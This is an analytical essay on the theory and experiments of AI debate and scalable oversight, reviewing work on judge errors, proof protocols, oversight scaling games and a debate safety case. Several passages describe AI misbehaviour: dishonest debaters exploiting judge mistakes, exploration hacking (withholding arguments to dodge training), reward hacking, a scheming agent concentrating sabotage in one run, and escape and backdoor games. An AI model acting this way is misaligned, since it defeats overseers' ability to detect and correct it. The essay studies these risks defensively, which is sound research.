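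Systematic mistakes may be rare, but a dishonest prover can look for them. Suppose people wrongly approve 0.1% of false claims, and Alice can defend a false answer in 10,000 ways, each ending in a different false claim that a person has to judge. On average, people will approve ten of those claims. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the chance that they approve at least one is above 99.99%. Alice needs only one, and she can find it without asking anybody, because debate already requires her to predict people's answers. She doesn't need to intend this, because training rewards whichever arguments win.

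### An opponent who can overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human judge as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. The spread of the distribution represents random slips. A systematic mistake is a question for which the distribution gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

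The theory of debate usually assumes that the computation that consults H would give a safe answer if run in full. The computation must therefore avoid H's systematic mistakes by asking other questions, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement. The alternative is to assume only that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

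Under a new debate rule, Bob first picks a set of questions to reject, which may make up at most ε of μ. When a person answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with his own. If people's mistakes make up no more than ε, an honest Bob can reject exactly those questions and correct the answers, but a dishonest Bob can replace just as many correct answers with wrong ones. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium if and only if some argument for her claim survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

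Suppose μ gives equal weight to a million questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob may reject 1,000. If 70,000 of the carmaker's 100,000 complaints describe a brake fault, he would have to falsify 20,000 answers to remove the majority, which is over his limit, so Alice wins. With the contract, he has to falsify only one answer out of 2,000, so she loses even if every clause is acceptable.

This is close to the ε-robustness of the single-prover protocols, but those protocols count errors among the questions used in the computation, while μ may include many unrelated ones. If μ covers a billion questions, Bob may reject a million, including every question about the complaints. Wei Dai made this point in a comment on the post, using the example of an oracle that identifies which computer programs eventually stop. The questions relevant to any one program are a tiny share of all questions about programs,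 so Bob could rewrite the oracle's answers to all of them. Alice could then establish only what she could prove without the oracle.

The choice of μ is therefore critical. One candidate is the distribution of questions that people normally answer. People may be reliable on these, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, and Irving warns that almost all of those could fall within the unreliable fraction ε. Bob could reject such questions, but then honest arguments that used them would fail too. The other candidate is the distribution of questions that the debates produce. Developers can observe this in the trained models' behaviour, but they have much less reason to think that people answer such questions well, and the distribution shifts whenever the debaters learn a new tactic.

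Bob's set of rejected questions is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as in cross-examination. Anyone can check whether a question is in the set by asking Cliff and then restoring him to his saved state. To confirm that Cliff doesn't reject too many questions, the judge samples questions from μ and counts his rejections. If ε = 0.1%, Cliff should reject about ten of 10,000 questions, and at three times that rate he would reject about 30. This check takes no human labour because nobody has to answer the questions. However, Cliff must decide in advance how he would treat every question that might come up. Irving doesn't know how to let him decide gradually, since the same question may come up in different branches of an argument.

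### Can anyone measure ε?

Irving wants assumptions about people to be experimentally verifiable. Dai objected that experiments cannot measure ε for many of the questions we would want people to settle, because we have no source of true answers to compare theirs with.

Irving gave two replies. The first was to compare ordinary judgments with those of a larger team with more expertise and time, which gives better answers to some questions. Developers can do this if they know μ. To be 95% confident that ε is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 comparisons with no discrepancies. Even then, they would have measured only disagreement with the experts, and would miss any mistakes that the experts share. The second reply was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that the work can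 tolerate, which may be larger or smaller than the true error rate.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that any such model of human error is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and a manipulator can choose the direction of those mistakes. In Irving's notation, H depends only on the question, but a real judge has also read what the debaters wrote.

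### When people have seen the model's answer

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard questions. They did much better than the model alone or people without help, which seemed to show that they could tell when the model was wrong.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

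That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at oversight. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers on a test with four options per question and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the pair scores 85%, because the person knows some answers the model gets wrong. But the pair catches none of the model's errors on the questions the person can't answer. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the strategy does no better than accepting all of the model's answers.

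Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants were unlikely to know the answers. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model was right on exactly three of the four. People scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which was worse than the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with it. When the model was right, the conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5. When it was wrong, the odds still roughly doubled. Showing people the model's arguments for both options made no significant difference overall, though it helped when the model was wrong.

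In a second experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing a stronger model's answer. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the people also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73%, and the group without them scored 74%. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

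The models were already old at the time, and no one debated against them. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), says that its null results concern only these simple protocols and are weak evidence against scalable oversight in general. The results do show that raters who have seen the same confident answer may not err independently, as the majority-vote calculations assume they do.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

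One can restrict the review to small checks and bound how often a person gets each one wrong, instead of making assumptions about people's opinions in general. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves a guarantee of this form. The claim must be either true or false, independently of human judgment. The person is the verifier and may make mistakes when carrying out a check.

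Two numbers describe each check. The first, q, is the highest probability with which a false claim passes if the person makes no mistake, whatever the model says. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by q̄ each time the claim passes a check. If any check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. The reviewer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim.

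If the claim is false, the value is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to 0, so on average it can't increase. In a game that is fair at best, a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. For the same reason, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies and the checks are not independent.

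A true claim can also be rejected. If the model gives an adequate reply with probability at least a, and the claim must pass n checks, it is accepted with probability at least (ac)^n, provided the reviewer has time for all n checks.

Zhang and colleagues work through a review of a matrix product. A model claims that A times B is C. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the reviewer picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times r. If C is wrong, this exposes the error at least half the time, so q = 1/2. Take c = 0.9915, a = 0.99 and δ = 5%:

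- Each pass has q̄ = 1 − 0.9915 × 0.5, or about 0.504, so it nearly doubles the evidence value.
- After four passes, the value is about 15, which is below the threshold of 20. After five it is about 31, and the reviewer accepts.
- A false product passes all five checks with probability at most 3.3%.
- A true product passes with probability at least (0.99 × 0.9915)^5, or 91%.

In this example, a reviewer who spends the same total effort multiplying the whole matrices is right 93.8% of the time. The risk of accepting a false product could be as high as 6.2%, which misses the 5% target. These reliability figures come from assumptions about mental effort, not measurements. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as assumed, it would also meet the target.

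Small checks help much less when each one is unlikely to catch an error. Suppose a conference schedule must satisfy 100 requirements, a false schedule fails one of them, and the organizer checks requirements at random with c = 0.99. Reaching δ = 5% takes 302 passes in a row. Even if the model always replies adequately, a correct schedule is then guaranteed only a 0.99^302, or about 5%, chance of acceptance, because a single mistaken judgment rejects it. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be quicker and would raise that guarantee to 37%, while accepting a false schedule at most 1% of the time.

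The theorem also assumes that c holds after every possible reply from the model. If a cleverly worded reply could make the reviewer misread half of the matrix checks, c would be 0.5 and a false product could pass five of them 24% of the time. The guarantee is strongest when the person compares plain facts, such as two times in a fixed record, because the model's reply then has little room to persuade. It doesn't help with "reasonable notice", where nobody knows q or c. Zhang and colleagues tested the dialogue only with AI models in both roles, so their simulations don't measure how reliably people carry out checks.

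### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Even a judge who never errs has limited time. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much a group of N people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of a task a score from 0 to 1. Each agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each state, and with private knowledge that rules some states out. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with high probability.

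For example, suppose a program scores 1 if both its login and its data handling are safe, and 0 otherwise. Alice has inspected the login and Rob, a robot, has inspected the data handling. Each thinks the other part has a 1/2 chance of being safe. Alice says she expects a score of 1/2. Rob concludes that the login is safe, because otherwise she would have said 0. He now knows the score and tells her, so they agree after two messages.

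Nayebi proves that some sets of objectives and priors require on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however much computing power the agents have and whatever protocol they use. From this, Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should settle on a short list.

The formula gives a modest number of bits for most lists of objectives one could write down. With ε = 1% and ignoring the constant factor, two agents with five objectives need about 130 bits. A hundred agents with 1,000 objectives need about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, which is far less than the text used to train a language model. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if each of 2^100 states needs its own. The theorem doesn't establish whether human values require that many objectives, which is an empirical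 question about people.

A stronger bound also grows with D, the number of states, which is often exponential in the size of a task. It applies to agents who first construct a shared prior by a particular method and whose beliefs shift only gradually with each bit. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, contrasts this with Aaronson's 2005 result for two agents who share a prior from the start. They need only about 1/(δε²) messages, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, regardless of D. For ε = δ = 10%, that is about 1,000 messages. The difficulty therefore comes largely from the differences between the agents' priors.

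The model's treatment of those differences is its weakest part. Agents can learn from a message only which states its sender has ruled out. Suppose Alice and Rob know the same facts about a program, but she gives it a 90% chance of being safe and he gives it 50%. Neither can learn anything from the other. Nayebi's algorithm for reaching agreement relies on messages to rule out states until some shared prior fits everyone's beliefs, which never happens here. In practice, people in this position look for new evidence or change how they weigh the old evidence, but the model includes neither.

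Nayebi defends the model as a best case because it assumes rational agents, perfect channels and no adversary, so anything hard in it must be at least as hard in reality. But the lower bound applies to worst-case objectives and priors, and real ones may be far easier. The criterion also requires agreement rather than correctness, so two agents who share a false belief about a program meet it without exchanging any bits.

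### Rare cases that sampling misses

If agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, rare states cause a further problem. Nayebi constructs two priors that differ only slightly, by an amount ν, and shows that agents using a certain family of sampling protocols need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start communicating. If ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, the number of samples grows exponentially. For example, if there are 50 states and ν = e^-50, the agents need on the order of 5 × 10^21 samples.

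A simpler calculation shows the same effect in testing. Suppose a model behaves disastrously in one case in a million. A test on 100,000 random cases misses this 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about three million cases. If there are 100 separate flaws, each as rare, the 100,000-case test will miss about 90 of them.

Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The proof shows only that sampling can fail to reveal a rare difference. It does not show that a model will find and exploit that difference, which would take optimisation or bad luck. If nothing pushes the model towards the difference, the model will still encounter it in only one in a million cases. Training for reward may well push the model towards it, just as a dishonest debater seeks out the questions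 that people get wrong.

The recommended response is to concentrate oversight on the parts of the state space where failure would do the most harm. Suppose a flaw appears once in a million cases, and testers can identify a risky 0.1% of cases that contains every occurrence. Within that slice the flaw appears once in 1,000 cases, so about 3,000 tests find it with 95% probability, compared with about three million tests across all cases. This works only if the slice the testers choose does contain the flaw.

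### Oversight across a gap in ability

None of these bounds estimates how often a weaker overseer catches a stronger model in practice. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by having 14 language models play games against each other. One side, the Guard, represents the overseer, and the other, Houdini, tries to escape oversight.

The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins one game in 11. Each model got a rating for each role in each game. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, and then fitted curves of game skill against general ability. The full curve is flat for models too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again where further ability brings no benefit. Where the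 data didn't show a flat part, they used a simpler fit.

The curves differed from game to game. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about planting hidden flaws in code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every link does. Suppose the ratings in both roles rise one point for each point of general ability, the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and the game favours Guards enough to make the two evenly matched. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. Two links raise this to 83% and five to 88%, but 20 links lower it to 78% because there are more chances to fail. If the game favours Houdini, direct oversight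 works best.

With the best number of links, the fitted curves give these estimates for a target 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
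| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates are not bounds, because they come from curves fitted to how particular models played when researchers prompted them to deceive. A soundness theorem covers every strategy a prover might use, as long as its assumptions hold. A model that had trained for months to beat the overseer might do far better than the curve predicts for its general rating. The estimates for chains also multiply the success rates of the links, which is valid only if the links fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between them could make errors compound.

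The 400-point figures also lie outside the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. In the code game, even the strongest attackers won only about half of their games against the weakest inspectors, and the 10% estimate comes from extending straight lines beyond that. Those lines may not stay straight. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, and the working flaws were no harder to spot. Once every model can write a working flaw, that advantage will stop growing unless stronger models also learn to hide flaws better.

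## From an equilibrium to a trained model

Researchers prompted the models to play those oversight games, but debate is meant for training. Most of its theorems describe an equilibrium, the state in which training is supposed to end. Irving and colleagues hoped that models would approach optimal play by debating copies of themselves, because self-play had produced very strong programs for Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2. Some kinds of equilibrium require more from training than others.

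### What each guarantee demands

Suppose Alice's answer rests on two papers, a false answer requires her to misreport one of them, and Bob has time to check only one. If Bob always checks paper 1, a lie about paper 2 earns Alice as much as the truth does. Once Bob learns to check paper 2, she can move the lie to paper 1, and they may keep switching indefinitely. If Bob instead tosses a coin to choose which paper to check, he catches half of all lies whichever paper she misreports, so honesty always earns her more.

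A dominant-strategy guarantee, like the one for sampling debate, lets developers use the coin-tossing Bob from the start. His strategy is fixed, so training Alice is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. She may still fail to find good arguments, but Bob catches her false answers at the guaranteed rate even when she is only partly trained.

A Stackelberg guarantee, such as the one for prover-estimator debate, requires Bob to play close to his best reply each time Alice changes her strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates against a strong opponent.

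A Nash guarantee requires both players to reach the equilibrium while both are still learning, and a game may have more than one equilibrium. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), debate needs training that converges to an equilibrium in which both debaters try to help the user.

Reaching an approximate equilibrium may not be enough. The theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if neither player could gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy, where ε = 1% and d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, this limit is 0.00016 for two rounds and 0.0000024 for five, while a single verdict can change Alice's payoff by almost 1. The theorem also requires that each assumption about Alice's arguments fail on at most one question in 6,400 for two rounds, or one in 410,000 for five.

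The training signal is also weak. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that developers would see a useful signal after on the order of ρ^d debates, compared with q^d for plain recursive debate. But payoffs are noisy. In the earlier obfuscated argument with 16 final steps, a dishonest Alice who bets on the last claim usually gains 1/16 and occasionally loses 15/16. It takes roughly 1,000 debates to distinguish her average payoff of 0 from the honest average of 1/64 with reasonable confidence, even though ρ^d is only 16.

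### Games with 2^1000 strategies

Each turn in a debate can be any text of a given length, so a turn of 1,000 bits offers N = 2^1000 strategies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, ask whether players can learn such a game at all. (This is a different group from the one behind the single-prover protocols.)

They measure learning by regret. A player's external regret after T rounds is the extra reward it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret per round goes to zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

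Standard methods keep a score for every strategy, which is impossible here. Chen and colleagues instead assume an optimisation oracle, which takes the opponent's past strategies and returns the best reply to them. In practice the oracle would be an AI model. An exact oracle is not enough, because an earlier lower bound shows that any efficient algorithm using one may have regret of order √N, which here is about 3 × 10^150.

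A method called "follow the perturbed leader" solves the problem by having the oracle add a random bonus to each strategy's past total and return the strategy with the highest sum. The regret is then of order √(T ln N). Since ln N is only 693, average regret falls to 5% after about 280,000 rounds, ignoring the constant factor.

That is sufficient for debate, which is zero-sum. In other games, players also need low internal regret, meaning that a player could not have gained much by replacing one strategy with another every time it was used. Chen and colleagues' new algorithm keeps both kinds of regret at order √(T ln N):

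1. It keeps a weighted list of possible replacements, such as "play k instead of i".
2. It plays a mixed strategy that these weighted replacements leave unchanged.
3. It updates the weights by averaging many noisy oracle answers. Because only replacements that the oracle has returned get any weight, the list stays short enough to compute with.

This takes on the order of T log(T/δ) oracle calls per round, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 280,000 rounds and δ = 1%, that is about five million calls per round, compared with one for external regret alone.

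The result assumes away much of the difficulty because it counts finding the best of 2^1000 replies as a single step. It also concerns play averaged over all versions of a model, but developers release only one version. In the example with two papers, Alice and Bob could each average out to a fair coin while being predictable at every moment.

Real debates may have helpful structure, since only a few sentences are relevant to any given question. Chen and colleagues show that if only r strategies earn high rewards, their algorithm soon plays almost only those strategies. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) gives efficient algorithms for a more general version, in which each player has to discover a small unknown set of better strategies.

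Chen and colleagues also added noise to debates between language models. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Only the debaters could see the passages. Adding random errors to the judge's feedback and randomness to the debaters' wording raised the share of correct verdicts (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence because they tried three kinds of noise. They also didn't train the models, so the experiment couldn't test convergence.

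### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou trained models in the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They also used QuALITY and began each debate with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. In this setup, the judge decides each final claim by a majority of several checks.

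Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim in each. After every iteration, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. (Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.) Every fifth iteration, they updated the prover with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. They rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for decompositions that led to correct answers, and penalized it for drifting from the original model.

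Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although training the larger one for 120 iterations took four days and 200 GB of GPU memory. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could read the passage.

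Guan and Hou match these failures to four assumptions of the theory:

| Assumption | What they observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator is calibrated | Highly variable scores, no consistent improvement |
| Decompositions are stable | Subclaims drifted away from their parent claims |
| Players approach best replies | The prover barely changed, and its reward was negative or near zero |
| The judge is reliable | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

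The experiment can't establish their conclusion that the mismatch between incentives and training is structural rather than a matter of scale. On their schedule, the prover received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and its output probabilities hardly moved from those of the original model. The models never came near an equilibrium, so the results give little information about whether longer training would reach one. The abstract's statement that agents "converge to degenerate strategies" is also hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed.

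The setup also differed from the protocol in the theorem. Guan and Hou trained the estimator for accuracy instead of having it play the zero-sum game, and it could give separate probabilities for subclaims instead of a joint distribution. The debates were shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou describe two baselines, direct answering and ordinary debate, but report no results for either and no final-answer accuracy. They sensibly recommend that future experiments first make the judge's verdicts reliable, then train the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and only then train both models together.

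Simpler forms of debate have worked better. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters made the judge more accurate, but training a single model to argue for one answer did not.

### Learning how the judge decides

The debate theorems treat the judge's rule as known, but a model in training has to discover it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* because they doubt that AI's main advantage over people is computing power. The extended Church–Turing thesis states that a Turing machine, or at most a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. AI systems are therefore unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned which cases nature produces.

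In their model, the judge follows one rule from a known set V. In each round, Alice proposes yes or no as the answer to a question, she and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments, and both see the verdict. A rule is valid if, for every question, there is exactly one answer that Alice can make the judge return whatever Bob replies. That answer counts as true. Alice makes a mistake when she proposes the other answer, but nobody tells her that it was a mistake.

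Lechner and colleagues first let the two debaters cooperate to minimise mistakes. An adversary chooses the questions and verdicts, but some rule in V must fit every verdict so far. The "debate learning dimension" of V is the largest number of mistakes that the adversary can force, however the debaters choose their answers and arguments. Since the truth stays hidden, the adversary can wait until the end to decide which earlier answers were wrong. The main positive theorem is that this dimension equals the best possible mistake bound for debaters who don't randomise. The debaters achieve this bound by considering every possible future course of training, and the theorem sets no limit on their computing time.

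One of their proofs illustrates this with a class of rules for one question and, say, 20 possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and the judge says yes only on hearing one particular argument. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need ten rounds to try them all. If they alternate between proposing yes and no, they make five mistakes in those ten rounds and then know the answer.

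Now suppose the judge may wrongly say no up to ten times. The debaters must try each argument 11 times, which takes 110 rounds and leads to 55 mistakes. In general, k misjudged rounds can force a number of mistakes proportional to k times the dimension, and a randomised strategy keeps the expected number to at most 16 times that product. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the true labels, k misleading rounds add little more than k mistakes when k is large.

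Random judge errors can make even a simple class unlearnable. Suppose all questions have the same answer, and the judge gets it right for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Taking the majority of past verdicts then leads to fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. But if the judge is also wrong in a random third of rounds, whatever the debaters argue, verdicts are right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then give no information about the answer, and the debaters get half of all questions wrong.

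Lechner and colleagues' other negative results concern debaters who compete. Bob can't win a round in which Alice gives a true answer with an irrefutable argument, so in the worst case he loses every round. Every strategy, including always conceding, therefore minimises his worst-case losses. In their example, Alice starts with a false answer and a weak argument a quarter of the time. If Bob always concedes, he never refutes the argument, so she never changes her answer. Lechner and colleagues recommend that Bob instead minimise regret, which counts only losses he could have avoided. The players' combined regret is then an upper bound on Alice's mistakes, and in the example she makes at most 1.5 on average.

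Lechner and colleagues also give a case in which players who minimise worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperative debaters make at most one mistake. One question reveals its answer as soon as anyone asks it. All the others have a known answer, but Alice has to guess which argument for it will survive. In the worst case she loses half the rounds through those guesses, so she counts as optimal even if she ignores the answer that the first question reveals. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore cooperation in training. But an Alice who did learn from that question would also count as optimal, so the example shows a weakness of worst-case regret as a measure and doesn't prove that competing debaters must fail. The mistake bound for cooperation also assumes that the debaters are trying to answer correctly, which is what oversight has to establish.

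### Training a single prover

Developers can also train one prover together with a verifier that is itself a neural network. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) reports a simple success on the task of detecting a blue plus sign in an image. During training, the networks discovered a proof protocol on their own, in which the prover sends the coordinates of the plus sign and the verifier looks there. If the image contains no plus sign, no coordinates will help a dishonest prover.

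Whether equilibria of such games always yield sound proofs depends on the rules. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that in the 2021 game, where the prover sends one message, a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier is neither necessary nor sufficient for completeness and soundness. It proposes a protocol with several rounds of messages to overcome this. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves that such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient in a game with two kinds of prover, a "helpful" one that argues for correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that argues for wrong ones. The verifier can do well in this game only if it resists the best sneaky arguments. In the paper's experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy and the verifier's resistance to attack both increased during training.

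These theorems describe an ideal verifier, while a real one is trained on labelled examples. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish between a low average error, which is the usual goal in machine learning, and a low error on the worst input, which soundness requires.

Self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this problem by keeping the verifier fixed. People design a proof system by hand, and training only teaches the prover to convince its verifier. A sound verifier therefore stays sound however badly training goes, and a poorly trained prover just proves fewer of its answers. But people have to be able to write the verifier, which they can do for checking whether an assignment satisfies a formula but not for judging what counts as "reasonable notice". Hammond and Adam-Day expect learned verifiers to scale better for this reason, but the soundness of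 a learned verifier has to be tested.

### Models that withhold their best arguments

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids some high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might know a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to learn about. If he uses it in one debate in a billion, the chance that it appears in any of a million training debates is 0.1%.

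Equilibrium theorems describe where players end up if each maximises its reward. They don't cover a model that withholds arguments, because that model isn't maximising its reward. Its scores can still level off as they would at an equilibrium, even though it isn't at one.

In prover-estimator debate, we can detect only some of these cases from average payoffs. If Alice withholds her best arguments, her payoff drops below the known honest level. If Bob withholds his, Alice's payoff rises, so a dishonest Alice can earn as much as an honest one should. Sampling debate is safer in this respect because Bob needs no training. Alice can still withhold arguments, which makes her less useful but doesn't make her false answers harder to catch.

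*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model isn't missing out on much reward. One could sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate the score that training should reach. One could also freeze Alice and train Bob further to see whether her reward falls, though this would help little if Bob is the one holding back. Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees, but the problem is better defined than detecting "scheming" because it concerns performance on a clear objective. UK AISI would like a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, perhaps by letting debaters extend answers that are correct but not the best available.

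### The assumptions of a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The debate sketch imagines an AI company using a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing one to two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, and ruling this out takes a long series of assumptions:

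1. Good enough debaters exist at a realistic size, with Bob needing at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice.
2. Training has levelled off, so small changes would help neither player.
3. No larger change would help either. This fails if training gets stuck, if a model is exploration hacking, or if it manipulates its own updates ("gradient hacking"). The sketch assumes that a slightly superhuman system can't do the last of these.
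4. Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of every argument and counterargument, which would be far too expensive to run.
5. That full examination would find the truth. It might not if the agent's knowledge comes from research experience that it can't put into an argument, or if a word changes meaning between subclaims. Prover-estimator debate has no check for such changes.
6. People rarely make systematic mistakes about the questions that reach them.
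7. The model that stands in for people during training predicts them accurately and doesn't collude with the debaters.
8. Small errors in subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. The sketch leaves the space for evidence on this point blank.
9. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising. Debates judge every action, and the company retrains the models at regular intervals.
10. A few bad actions can't cause a disaster, and separate runs can't coordinate.

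The last assumption requires the error rate to be low within each run, not just on average. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the next, which gives the same average error rate but sabotages one run in ten.

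The sketch reduces this risk by putting the finished paper through several more debates and using it only if it passes every one. It concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The argument also doesn't extend to high-stakes uses, where a single bad action could be catastrophic and retraining afterwards would come too late.

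## Correct, honest and harmless answers

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes the goal of debate training as honesty but measures success by how rarely the model makes mistakes. A model can be honest but mistaken, and it can give correct, honest answers to serve its own goals.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a secure encryption library, and it recommends library D. The answer is correct if D is secure, honest if it is the model's best judgment, and harmless, in the sense used here, if it serves no hidden purpose. Each property can hold without the other two:

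- **Correct only.** The model believes D has a hole that it could exploit later, and recommends D for that reason. Someone has already fixed the hole, so D is secure.
- **Honest only.** The model wrongly believes that D is secure. It trusts three other libraries just as much, but picks D as a signal to another copy of itself.
- **Harmless only.** The model knows that D is insecure, but the programmer seems to like D and the model has learned to agree with people. It has no further plan, though its advice may still do damage.

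### Why the theorems concern correctness

In the debate theorems, a computation that consults human judgment determines the right answer to each question. In their proof about equilibria, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice dishonest whenever her answer differs from the right answer. This is reasonable because they assume she could answer the question and every subclaim correctly, so her best judgment would match the truth.

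UK AISI warns that the debate "could output anything" when no perfect answer exists. The theorem guarantees a minimum payoff only to a prover who knows the answers. Suppose that, in a debate with two rounds and ρ = 4, Alice is 70% sure the answer is yes. If Bob also says 70%, her expected opening reward is 0.7/64 for "yes" and 0.3/64 for "no", so she should give her best guess. But Bob loses whatever she gains, so he could instead say 0% whenever she says yes and 100% whenever she says no, and she may have no argument that proves him wrong.

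Questions that nobody knows the answer to also weaken the guarantee for all the others. The theorem holds only if its assumptions fail very rarely, so if a tenth of the questions are of this kind, it doesn't apply even to the other nine-tenths.

The safety case sketch partly avoids the problem by limiting the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements. According to the sketch, the protocol also returns no answer when an argument is unstable. But in the published protocol, Alice states an answer at the start of every debate, and developers can't tell from her average payoff which answers to discard.

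### Testing a definition of honesty

UK AISI's proposed definition of honesty uses small circuits that can call the model at each gate. The model is honest if no such circuit can distinguish its correct runs from its incorrect ones better than chance by more than a margin of order ε. The idea is that a model giving its best judgment has no further information that would reveal its errors.

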